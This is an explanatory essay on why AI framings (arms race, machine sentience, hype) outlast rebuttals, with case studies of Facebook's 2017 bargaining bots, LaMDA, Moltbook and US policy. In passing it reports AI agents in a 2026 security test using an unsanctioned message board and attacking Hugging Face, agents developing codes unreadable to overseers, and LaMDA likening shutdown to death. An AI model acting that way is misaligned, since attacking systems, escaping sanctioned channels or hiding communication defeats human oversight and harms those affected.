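# Why Discredited Framings of AI Persist and What Has Corrected Them

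## Three framings of AI and what it means to correct one

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) keeps returning to the claims that nations are in an arms race for it, that a chatbot has suddenly come alive, and that the whole thing is hype. Critics have rebutted all three, but prominent people were still advancing them in 2026. Communication scholars call an account like this a *framing*, a way of presenting a subject that selects some features and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Psychologists, media researchers and political scientists have each studied why ideas outlast their refutations. Anyone asking this about the three AI framings first has to say which parts are discredited, because each framing mixes refuted statements with questions that remain open.

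In the *race framing*, AI development is a contest between nations, chiefly the United States and China, that one side will win. The US government's *AI Action Plan* opens by stating that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

In the *sentience framing*, a particular AI system has suddenly become conscious or acquired a will of its own. In spring 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published an essay, based largely on his conversations with the chatbot Claude, whose title included the claim that Claude "appears to be conscious". Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026) reproduces his rule that the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine survives, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious.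 Haggstrom, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, described the response as "an avalanche of mockery".

In the *hype framing*, AI's abilities are nothing but marketing. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued along these lines in *The AI Con* (2025). Scroll.in, an Indian news site, gives their answers to some popular questions, including whether scientists have created an artificial lifeform that can think ("They wish") and whether AI will replace all our jobs ("LOL"). The same passage describes AI as a marketing term "as much as" a distinct set of techniques, which is milder than the hype framing because it implies that the techniques exist.

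### Claims and framings

A *factual claim* is a statement inside a framing that evidence can show to be true or false. "Framing" is a looser term. De Vreese and Lecheler's *Framing Theory* notes that scholars have no single agreed definition of it, though the usual starting point is the political scientist Robert Entman's. Entman's *Framing* (1993) says that to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable), in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a teaching summary of the article, lists placement, repetition and association with familiar symbols as ways to make an aspect more salient.

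The race framing does all four jobs. The problem is that China might get ahead, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's "biggest risk" on AI in June 2026 (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The cause is Chinese effort plus American hesitation. The moral judgment is that an American lead is good and a Chinese one is dangerous. The remedy is to build faster and regulate less. Someone could accept every number that an advocate of this framing cites and still think the biggest risk lies elsewhere, such as in accidents or unemployment, and no measurement would prove either of them wrong.

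Evidence can show that a framing rests on false claims, omits something important, or misleads. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that perceptions of an AI arms race could lead great powers to disregard investments in safety and security. A framing that treats staying ahead as the whole problem can easily omit this risk.

A misleading framing is harder to pin down, because every sentence in it may be accurate. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) gives the example of the writer A.J. Jacobs, who tried to live for 48 hours without AI and concluded that it was nearly impossible because AI optimises the power grid and grocery supply chains, and machine learning filters spam out of Gmail. Karpf objects that "AI" now refers to mundane machine learning, the most advanced systems and machines that do not yet exist. He considers this useful for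 the industry and annoying for everyone watching it.

Karpf criticizes the industry but rejects the bare hype framing, that AI is "nothing but marketing". He writes that AI "isn't vaporware" (a product that a company announces and never delivers), but that the promised AI future is. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term names no coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their own work is supremely important and demands investment. Showing that an AI system can do difficult work would refute the bare hype framing, but it would not refute Karpf's claim about the promised future, Bender's about the term or Seymour's about motives,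 each of which needs its own evidence.

### One slogan, four claims

"The US is in an AI arms race with China" sounds like a single statement. It contains at least four.

1. *The two governments are after the same thing.* The evidence would be each government's plans, budgets and instructions to its own officials, which count for more than speeches to foreigners. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race"?*, a podcast discussion from June 2026, starts from the premise that the two countries have different AI strategies. A critic whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes goes further and says that people in the West are almost alone in promoting the stronger forms of the race narrative.
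2. *The competitors are nations.* Here one would look at who pays for the largest AI systems, who decides when to release them, and whose releases make a developer hurry. The same critic holds that a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) does exist, but that mostly American companies are running it against one another.
3. *One side can win, and the win will last.* Gaps between the two countries' best systems, tracked over several years, would bear on this, as would the time a follower needs to copy a leader. Part of it is a forecast, though, and nothing measurable today can settle whether a future lead would be permanent. Bessent's warning in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won, which Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported, depends almost wholly on this claim.
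4. *Restraint at home gives the lead away.* Senator Ted Cruz put it this way when announcing a 2025 hearing, in words that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records: the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. To test this, one would ask whether particular rules delayed particular products, how that delay compares with shortages of chips, electricity or skilled people, and whether China's own rules slow its developers too.

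The word "arms" in "arms race" adds a military claim. CSET's researchers searched more than 4,000 articles for what they called the competition frame and counted "arms race" as only one version of it, alongside phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent".

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Evidence that Beijing wants something different from Washington would undermine the first but not the third, because a country can gain a lasting advantage without aiming for one. The fourth could be false even in a real race if the rules in question caused little delay. The answers can also change over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even if China is not racing at present, it may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. A rebuttal of the first claim could therefore be correct when an expert writes it and wrong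 two years later, partly because people ignored it.

Expert rebuttals need the same sorting. Expert opposition is a reason to check which claim the experts addressed and what evidence they brought, but it does not make a whole framing false. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, replying to Dawkins in The Nerve, argued that people are prone to see consciousness where there is none, and that intelligence and consciousness going together in humans does not mean they go together in general. This is a good objection to Dawkins's inference from impressive sentences to a conscious mind, but by itself it does not establish that Claude lacks consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks no one is in a position to settle the general question, and he opens the first chapter of *AI and Consciousness* with a heading stating that experts do not know and neither does the reader. The critic of the race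 narrative calls it "a fiction" only "in significant regards", a qualification that is easy to lose in retelling.

### What would count as a correction

*Elite discourse* is what officials, legislators, company leaders, prominent journalists and leading experts say in public. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on earlier political science to argue that public opinion often depends on which frames elites use. Elites also use frames to push for change. CSET sorted uses of the competition frame by whether they were meant to motivate a change, explain the world or criticise the frame itself. The Americans who most often used it to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

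The words "in public" matter in that definition because officials can change their public language without changing their private calculations, or the reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes a news column about President Biden's senior staff. Its writers recalled that whatever the staff said publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, every background conversation came back to China.

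Success in correcting a claim can mean any of five things, and much confusion comes from reporting one as another. Suppose a newspaper prints a false story about a chatbot that disobeyed its makers. At the first level, *the source is amended*. The newspaper fixes its story, but other outlets may have already copied it, and their versions stay up. At the second level, *coverage stops repeating the claim*. This can happen simply because reporters have moved on, while readers go on believing the story. At the third level, *beliefs change*. A senator whose constituents no longer believe the story may still repeat it in a speech, either because it is useful or because the senator never heard that it was corrected. At the fourth level, *elite discourse changes*, and people like the senator drop the claim or start to qualify it. The bill that the story helped to inspire may still pass as drafted.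 At the fifth level, *decisions change*. The levels need not come in order. For example, a legislature can drop a bill for lack of money, rather than because of any correction, while every member still believes the story.

Bessent's statements during 2026 show how far apart the fourth and fifth can be. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) summarises a speech he gave in New York in November, after his warnings of June and September. He described a dialogue with Beijing on the shared risks of "super intelligence", including exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and communication about serious incidents. The dialogue is itself a modest decision, but it came without a commitment to slow AI development, and competition for technological leadership continued while Bessent talked of cooperation. An important official had broadened his language, but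 policy on the pace of development had not followed. There is also no sign that a correction caused the change in language. An approaching summit, or the diplomacy after one, would explain it just as well.

### Why a framing might outlast its rebuttals

There are six candidate explanations. All are hypotheses, and more than one could be true of the same framing.

- Memory may be at fault, if people go on reasoning from a claim after they have accepted that it is false (psychologists call this the continued influence effect).
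- Repetition may make a statement feel true because it has become familiar.
- News routines may favour contests and sudden awakenings over qualifications, and so keep the old account in front of readers.
- A framing may last because it serves the interests of people with the means to repeat it.
- Missing data may leave a claim standing, when companies or governments do not publish what anyone would need to check it.
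- A core of truth may protect the false parts, since people who have noticed what is right in a framing have some reason to distrust a correction that dismisses all of it.

One remark can fit several of these at once. In September 2026 reporters asked US Attorney General Todd Blanche about technology leaders' warnings that advanced AI could pose serious risks. Blanche answered that America cannot lose the race to China, and that everybody says that, "but they say it because it's true". IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026) also reports his refusal to have the Justice Department regulate AI. A listener could think Blanche was treating repetition as evidence, defending a policy he already favoured, or pointing to a real rivalry.

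Critics of the race framing most readily explain it by the interests it serves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the arms race narrative as a political tool that holds back regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. That may well be right, but showing who benefits from a claim does not show whether it is true, since a true claim can be as useful to a company as a false one. Any side can also use this argument against its opponents. Seymour uses it against people who warn of extinction, and a company could use it against critics who sell books.

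Anthis and colleagues come closest to studying persistence for AI in particular. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Drawing on earlier research, they say that how far a frame spreads and how long it lasts depend on its "resonance", or how well it fits a group's interests, everyday experience and cultural heritage. They suspect that the picture of AI as a humanlike machine, which decades of films have reinforced, will be very hard to remove. They also suspect that people may be easier to persuade about what a chatbot is, because they have not yet settled on an answer (interviewees tried "assistant", "proto-entity" and "invisible friend").

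They also describe how a careful message can backfire. As "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" spreads, the call for regulation gets dropped, and the prediction excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. The same thing could happen to corrections, which tend to be longer than the slogans they answer. But they say plainly that the study did not measure what frames cause, and its suggestions about why framings persist still need to be tested.

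The hypotheses make different predictions. If memory is the main cause, false claims should linger even among people with no stake in AI. If interests are the main cause, people who know the correction should keep repeating the claim. If a lack of data has kept a dispute going, publishing the missing figures should end it. If a claim persists because it is partly true, a correction that concedes the true part should work better than one that denies everything.

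Different kinds of evidence can test these predictions at different levels. Documented cases let researchers trace a claim from its first appearance to its last correction, though a single case rarely shows what caused what. Content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts, can show whether coverage stopped repeating a claim, but not whether readers stopped believing it. Researchers can measure belief with laboratory experiments, in which they give a correction to some people at random and compare them with the rest, or with surveys, which cover far more of the public with much less control. Field experiments on legislators involve the people whose words and votes the predictions concern, but often use a cruder measure of success, such as whether an office opened an email.

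## Reports that a machine has come alive, 2017 to 2026

Before Dawkins's essay on Claude, news organisations around the world ran stories in 2017, 2022 and early 2026 about a machine that had acquired a mind, or at least a will of its own. Each time, people who knew the technology explained within days what was wrong with the story. The three episodes differ in what those people refuted and in how widely the corrections spread.

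### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an experiment in which two programs bargained over how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This gave them fluent English, but they compromised too readily. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score.

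After each negotiation, every word the learning program had produced received a credit of

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the program's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation and t is the word's position in it. The researchers set γ to 0.95, so later words counted slightly more. No term in the expression rewards English, so if a garbled sentence led to a good deal, the training made that sentence more likely. When both programs learned this way at the same time, each adapted to the other's garbled sentences, and they gradually began writing lines such as "i can i i everything else". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something.

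The researchers let only one program learn while the other stayed fixed as an imitator of people, and after every four rounds of reinforcement learning they trained the learner on human dialogue again. A little drift remained, but the program could negotiate with people, few of whom seemed to notice that it was a machine. The June paper describes both changes, so the researchers had dealt with the problem about six weeks before anyone reported an emergency.

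Facebook supplied some of the material for the later headlines. Its announcement of 14 June, *Deal or no deal*, stated that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". An early report, TheWrap's *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*, added that researchers "had to pause the experiment". On 14 July the website Co.Design ran a fairly sober article that included the garbled dialogue, and the next day Elon Musk told US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation.

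In *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, an article for the Indian fact-checker BOOM, Sneha (2017) traced how the story then spread. On 29 July the site Inquisitr combined the dialogue with a comparison to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times followed on 30 July, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. Each could run the story without speaking to a researcher. By 1 August the British tabloid The Sun was asking "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

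IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* quoted Kevin Warwick, a robotics professor, who warned that nobody knew what the bots were saying and that the same behaviour in military machines could be lethal. This worry about future systems could be reasonable even though nothing alarming had happened at Facebook.

Researchers quickly rebutted the coverage. Batra called it "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July. A day later the technology news site The Register published *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, in which the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the programs "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Lipton also blamed corporate laboratories for promoting their work so aggressively. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still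 running.

But the fact-checkers did not agree on what they were correcting. Lewis also told Snopes that "we stopped those experiments", meaning the ones in which the bots had drifted from English. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* concluded that Facebook did shut the AI down, because it was "too dumb". Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably did involve shutting them down briefly. The word "language" was also ambiguous, and the linguist Mark Liberman began Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me* by conceding that linguists do not get to decide how people use it. The clearly false claim was that the researchers stopped out of fear.

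At least one outlet amended its story. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now ends with a note that the researchers abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the required work. But the headline, which is all many people read, still has the robots "shut down". A wire report on Batra's complaint, Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), repeated the supposed malfunction in its headline.

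The coverage faded within days, as news coverage usually does with or without a correction. In July 2021 the story was circulating on social media again, and USA Today published another fact-check. In September 2026 it returned to the opinion pages when Tewari (2026), in *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, wrote that "Facebook had to shut down the duo". Manish Tewari is an Indian member of parliament and a former information minister, so the claim was still part of elite discourse nine years after the correction. He accurately explains that the drift resulted from rewarding deals but not English. He also connects it to a serious incident of July 2026, in which around 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unsanctioned message board, and some went on to attack the software repository Hugging Face. His argument does not depend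 on the shutdown, which may be one reason nobody removed the claim.

Eleven days later the Spanish news site Qué! ran *Bob y Alice* (2026), billing it in the headline as the true story of the two AIs and why they endanger humanity today. Qué! opened the article's summary by saying that AI can surprise us even when it does nothing extraordinary.

### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine, 2022

Unlike the Facebook programs, LaMDA, a language model that Google built for open-ended conversation, produced claims in fluent English about what it was. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2021 and came to believe that it was a person. Nitasha Tiku told his story in the Washington Post on 11 June 2022, and Lemoine published a transcript the same day. LaMDA's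 replies in the transcript included statements that it was a person and that being switched off would be like death.

Most experts who commented thought the transcript was no evidence of sentience, mainly because of how Lemoine had obtained it. He had told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and then asked whether that was true. A system trained to continue conversations plausibly tends to accept the premise of a question like that. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, which is also the best objection to his own interview. The AI researcher Janelle Shane made the same point by interviewing another language model, GPT-3, about being a squirrel, and it gave an enthusiastic description of a squirrel's life.

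Lemoine and a collaborator had also assembled the transcript from several sessions and edited their own questions, though not the answers. One of LaMDA's answers listed time with friends and family as a source of joy, although LaMDA had no family. Lemoine said that his belief rested on his religious convictions. None of this proves that LaMDA had no experiences, but the transcript would have looked much the same either way, so it could not support Lemoine's conclusion.

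Lemoine had also told Tiku that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old child who happened to know physics. That is a judgement about LaMDA's ability, which is a separate question from whether it was conscious. Some of the coverage confused the two. That same week, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who had reviewed and dismissed Lemoine's claims, published an essay in The Economist about how impressive LaMDA was. The headline described neural networks as "making strides towards consciousness", so a reader could easily have taken the essay as support for Lemoine.

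Critics of these reports could cause the same confusion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lemoine's idea "nonsense on stilts" and argued that such systems only match patterns. His argument was a good reason to distrust the transcript, but readers could easily take it as a forecast that language models would never do much. Anyone who did would have been badly surprised by the models of the next few years.

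Google suspended Lemoine before the article appeared and dismissed him in July, citing breaches of its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post had no false report to correct, because Tiku had accurately described what Lemoine believed and had included Google's denial. Readers therefore got the correction along with the claim, but similar stories kept appearing. In February 2023 the New York Times published a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot under the headline "I Want to Be Alive". Columbia Journalism Review listed that headline alongside others about a "scarily intelligent robot" that could do your job and an AI that might kill humans. Together, the headlines presented a chatbot's supposed feelings, its abilities and its dangers as one subject.

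ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, routinely denied having feelings, a change from LaMDA. Nothing shows that Lemoine's case was the reason. If a developer trains a model to deny being conscious, the denial is no better evidence than LaMDA's assertion was.

### Moltbook, 2026

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum where AI agents could post and people could only read. Most of the agents were language models running on a program called OpenClaw, which let them take actions such as posting without a person typing each instruction. Within days, posts appeared founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and proposing a language that only agents could understand. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines' progress runs beyond human control.

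Corrections again took only days. On 2 February, *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) reported that the viral posts had not held up. The next day, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a researcher had traced the three most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The security firm Wiz had meanwhile found that the site's database was open to anyone and that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a person could post as any of the agents.

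So people could have written the famous posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to work out how often people were involved, using the timing of 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. An OpenClaw agent left to itself wakes on a regular cycle, at least four hours long on Moltbook, looks at the site, perhaps posts, and goes dormant again. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Regular gaps between posts therefore suggest that the agent was running by itself, and irregular gaps suggest that a person was stepping in.

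To measure this, Li took each agent with at least five posts and calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts, which is the standard deviation (the typical spread) divided by the average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours give a score above 1.5. Li left out comments because agents can reply at once when another user mentions them. He classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

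| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of classifiable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li then searched for the first appearance of six viral themes: claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages and the phrase "my human". Li could classify the first poster for four of them, and none was clearly autonomous. The first agents to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing, and the first to post against humans fell in the ambiguous range, at 0.88. Li could not classify the first posters for secret languages and "my human".

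The method has larger gaps. More than 82% of agents posted too rarely to classify, so the percentages are based on only 9,838 of 55,932 agents. Li had no posts of known authorship to check the timing test against, so its error rate is unknown. The keyword search is also crude. It traced the consciousness story to a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may be unrelated to the posts that later made the news.

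Li mainly used an outage to check his method. When Moltbook returned on 3 February, no agent could log in until its owner restored its access. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he writes that autonomous agents resumed before people re-engaged. He says the outage lasted 44 hours, though by his own dates it lasted about 68. He did the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

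Li also treats a fall in a topic's popularity after the outage as a sign that people had been driving it. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which fits that interpretation. But "my human" fell almost fourfold too, which Li attributes to a disruption of Moltbook's own topic suggestions to agents. The other falls could likewise have had causes other than human involvement.

Even a perfect timing test would not show who wrote the words. For The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves* (2026), a reporter set up an agent and approved each message before it went out, but the agent wrote every word and mostly chose its own topics. The timing of its messages would depend on when the reporter looked at the screen, so the test could easily count the agent as human-influenced. Conversely, the test could miss the influence of an owner who wrote an obsession with consciousness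 into an agent's personality file once and then left it to post on schedule for weeks.

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this second route by studying the OpenClaw software and 361,605 posts. They argue that what an agent writes depends mainly on its personality file, its instructions and the text it has just read. Posts about the agents' own nature made up 21.3% of the total, twice their share of topics, and many expressed distress. They suggest that this comes from training on language that only humans had produced. On their account, an agent could write about dreading its own end without anyone prompting it at that moment, and the post still wouldn't be a sign of a new mind.

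Together, the two studies are strong evidence against the claim that a society of machines had spontaneously awakened on Moltbook. They do not show that people wrote everything on the site, and Li himself objects to dismissing it as pure fabrication.

Coverage kept repeating the story, even within one publication. On 6 February, three days after Kahn's article, Fortune published an Associated Press report, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), under a headline about agents starting a religion and plotting "to overthrow humans". There is no sign that Musk withdrew his remark.

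### Whether any AI could be conscious

Critics refuted claims about particular events in these episodes. Serious people still disagree about whether some AI system is or could be conscious.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes the most restrictive line among company leaders. In his August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he predicted that within two or three years developers could use existing methods to build "seemingly conscious AI", systems that show every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. They would have fluent language, long memory, a consistent personality and claims of inner experience, among other features. He fears that many people will be convinced and will campaign for AI rights. He therefore wants companies to avoid building such systems, and he considers research on the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous.

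Researchers on AI welfare have similar doubts about chatbots' testimony but do not rule out that AI systems could have welfare. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have morally significant interests in the near future. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their models and prepare policies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The company presented this ability as an easy precaution under uncertainty and did not claim that Claude can suffer.

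Much of the disagreement is about whether consciousness depends on what a system computes or on what kind of thing it is. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed that it depends on computation. They drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system broadcasts information widely among its parts, and checked AI systems against it. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Anil Seth, who also answered Dawkins, thinks the assumption is probably wrong. In his view, consciousness is closely tied to being alive and having a body that must constantly regulate itself to survive, which a better program would not provide.

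Neither side relies on what a chatbot reports about itself. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this a gaming problem, because a model trained on human descriptions of experience can reproduce the usual signs of experience whether or not it has any. The problem undercuts Lemoine's transcript as evidence. It also undercuts Dawkins's interrogation test, since a longer conversation gives the model more chances to produce those signs. A chatbot's denials are equally unreliable. Birch worries that millions of people will see minds in chatbots that have none, and also that a real and very alien form of consciousness might one day arise in AI without anyone recognising it.

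Lipton's comparison to a bowl of noodles makes the question of AI consciousness sound settled. A reader who accepts it in 2017 and later learns that respected researchers take the question seriously has some reason to wonder what else the debunkers overstated.

### Why one correction did not protect against the next story

Batra watched the reaction to Moltbook and told Kahn that it was like seeing the "same movie play out over and over again". The reactions were similar, but the machines' behavior had a different cause each time. The Facebook programs drifted from English because training rewarded them only for deals. LaMDA had followed its questioner's lead. The agents on Moltbook were finished models that were no longer learning, and when they asked for private channels they were probably producing what a bot in a science fiction story, or a person on Reddit, would be likely to write.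 Even someone who fully understood the 2017 correction would have learned only a fact about reward functions, which was no help in judging a screenshot from Moltbook.

The corrections could have taught readers a more general lesson, which was to ask who prompted the machine, what it learned from, and whether anyone had checked the original. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna's newsletter, came close to this when it pointed out that models built on conversational text naturally produce text that looks like conversation. But most corrections addressed a single story and stopped circulating when it did. Many readers in 2026 had probably never seen the fact-checks of 2017. No one seems to have measured what readers believed before and after any of the three, so it is unclear whether people forgot the corrections, rejected them or never saw them. The laboratory experiments and surveys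 discussed later bear on that question.

Press coverage of Batra's experiment may also have helped to produce the Moltbook story. Batra said the agents' training data no doubt included that coverage, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, the agents learned to write about having a secret language from articles about earlier bots with one, and journalists then reported what the agents wrote as news.

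Stories about machines inventing their own language are sometimes true. Researchers have known since at least 2017 that agents that learn together often develop their own codes, and Kahn warned that future agents trained this way might become hard to monitor. In September 2026 the start-up Emergence reported that agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models had developed shorthand and new word meanings, and that up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people. Euronews covered the report in *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). In the Ukrainian version, *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* (2026), 24 Канал wrote that the bots were hiding their conversations from observers, which adds an intention to what may have been only abbreviation. A reader who had learned from the Facebook and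 Moltbook stories that such reports are nonsense would have dismissed the shorthand along with the claim that the bots were hiding something.

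## The arms race framing in US policy, 2017 to 2026

The arms race framing has been in steady use in Washington since 2017, under both parties, even as experts kept publishing rebuttals. Stories about machines coming alive, by contrast, fade within weeks. Officials have used the race framing to justify policies that contradict one another.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The fullest account of the American reaction is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article critical of the race framing. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with Coleman Snell, Transformer's own editor, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has criticised race talk since 2018. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also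 funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The article discloses this funding and names Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's policy on China, so the funding evidently did not stop the author from discussing the funder's role. The article's dates and quotations are mostly matters of public record, but its suggestions about motive are the critics' interpretation.

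Some of the earliest uses of the arms race framing were pitches for money or defences against regulation. Sam Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials came to see this as a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by senators about the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Military suppliers later used the framing too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, which received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

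In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, used the framing to call for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Several officials behind the controls had worked for the commission or for CSET, the research centre that counted uses of the competition frame.

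In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how an early concern that anyone might misuse advanced AI became, around 2021 and 2022, a concern that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. After ChatGPT appeared, three further ideas spread in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Anyone who believes all three will think that delaying China by even a year or two could be decisive. The United States could impose such a delay only through chips.

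### DeepSeek and the turn to deregulation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report some safety information. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind only four months earlier.

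After R1, David Sacks and Dario Amodei agreed that the race was close but drew opposite lessons. Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung" American companies. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted more government intervention. ChinaTalk quotes him as calling export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In an op-ed two weeks before R1, Amodei (2025) had already called for strong controls, arguing that China was trying to catch up.

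The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the word "race" but changed what winning meant. Biden's officials had mostly defined winning as reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", the chips, software and models that AI services are built from. By that definition, selling chips to China can be a way to win. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting this stack as the administration's new priority and says American technology businesses had by then earned as much as they could under the export controls. The government later let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under conditions.

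Supporters of containment objected. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, said in Senate testimony that even Biden had not acted decisively or quickly enough, and that access to chips remained the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). The consultancy American Global Strategies, however, used the race framing to argue against heavy-handed attempts to slow China down in its strategy paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*.

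Opponents of domestic regulation also used the framing. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race while its chief executive argued against a patchwork of state laws. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, applied the same reasoning to weapons. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his view that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

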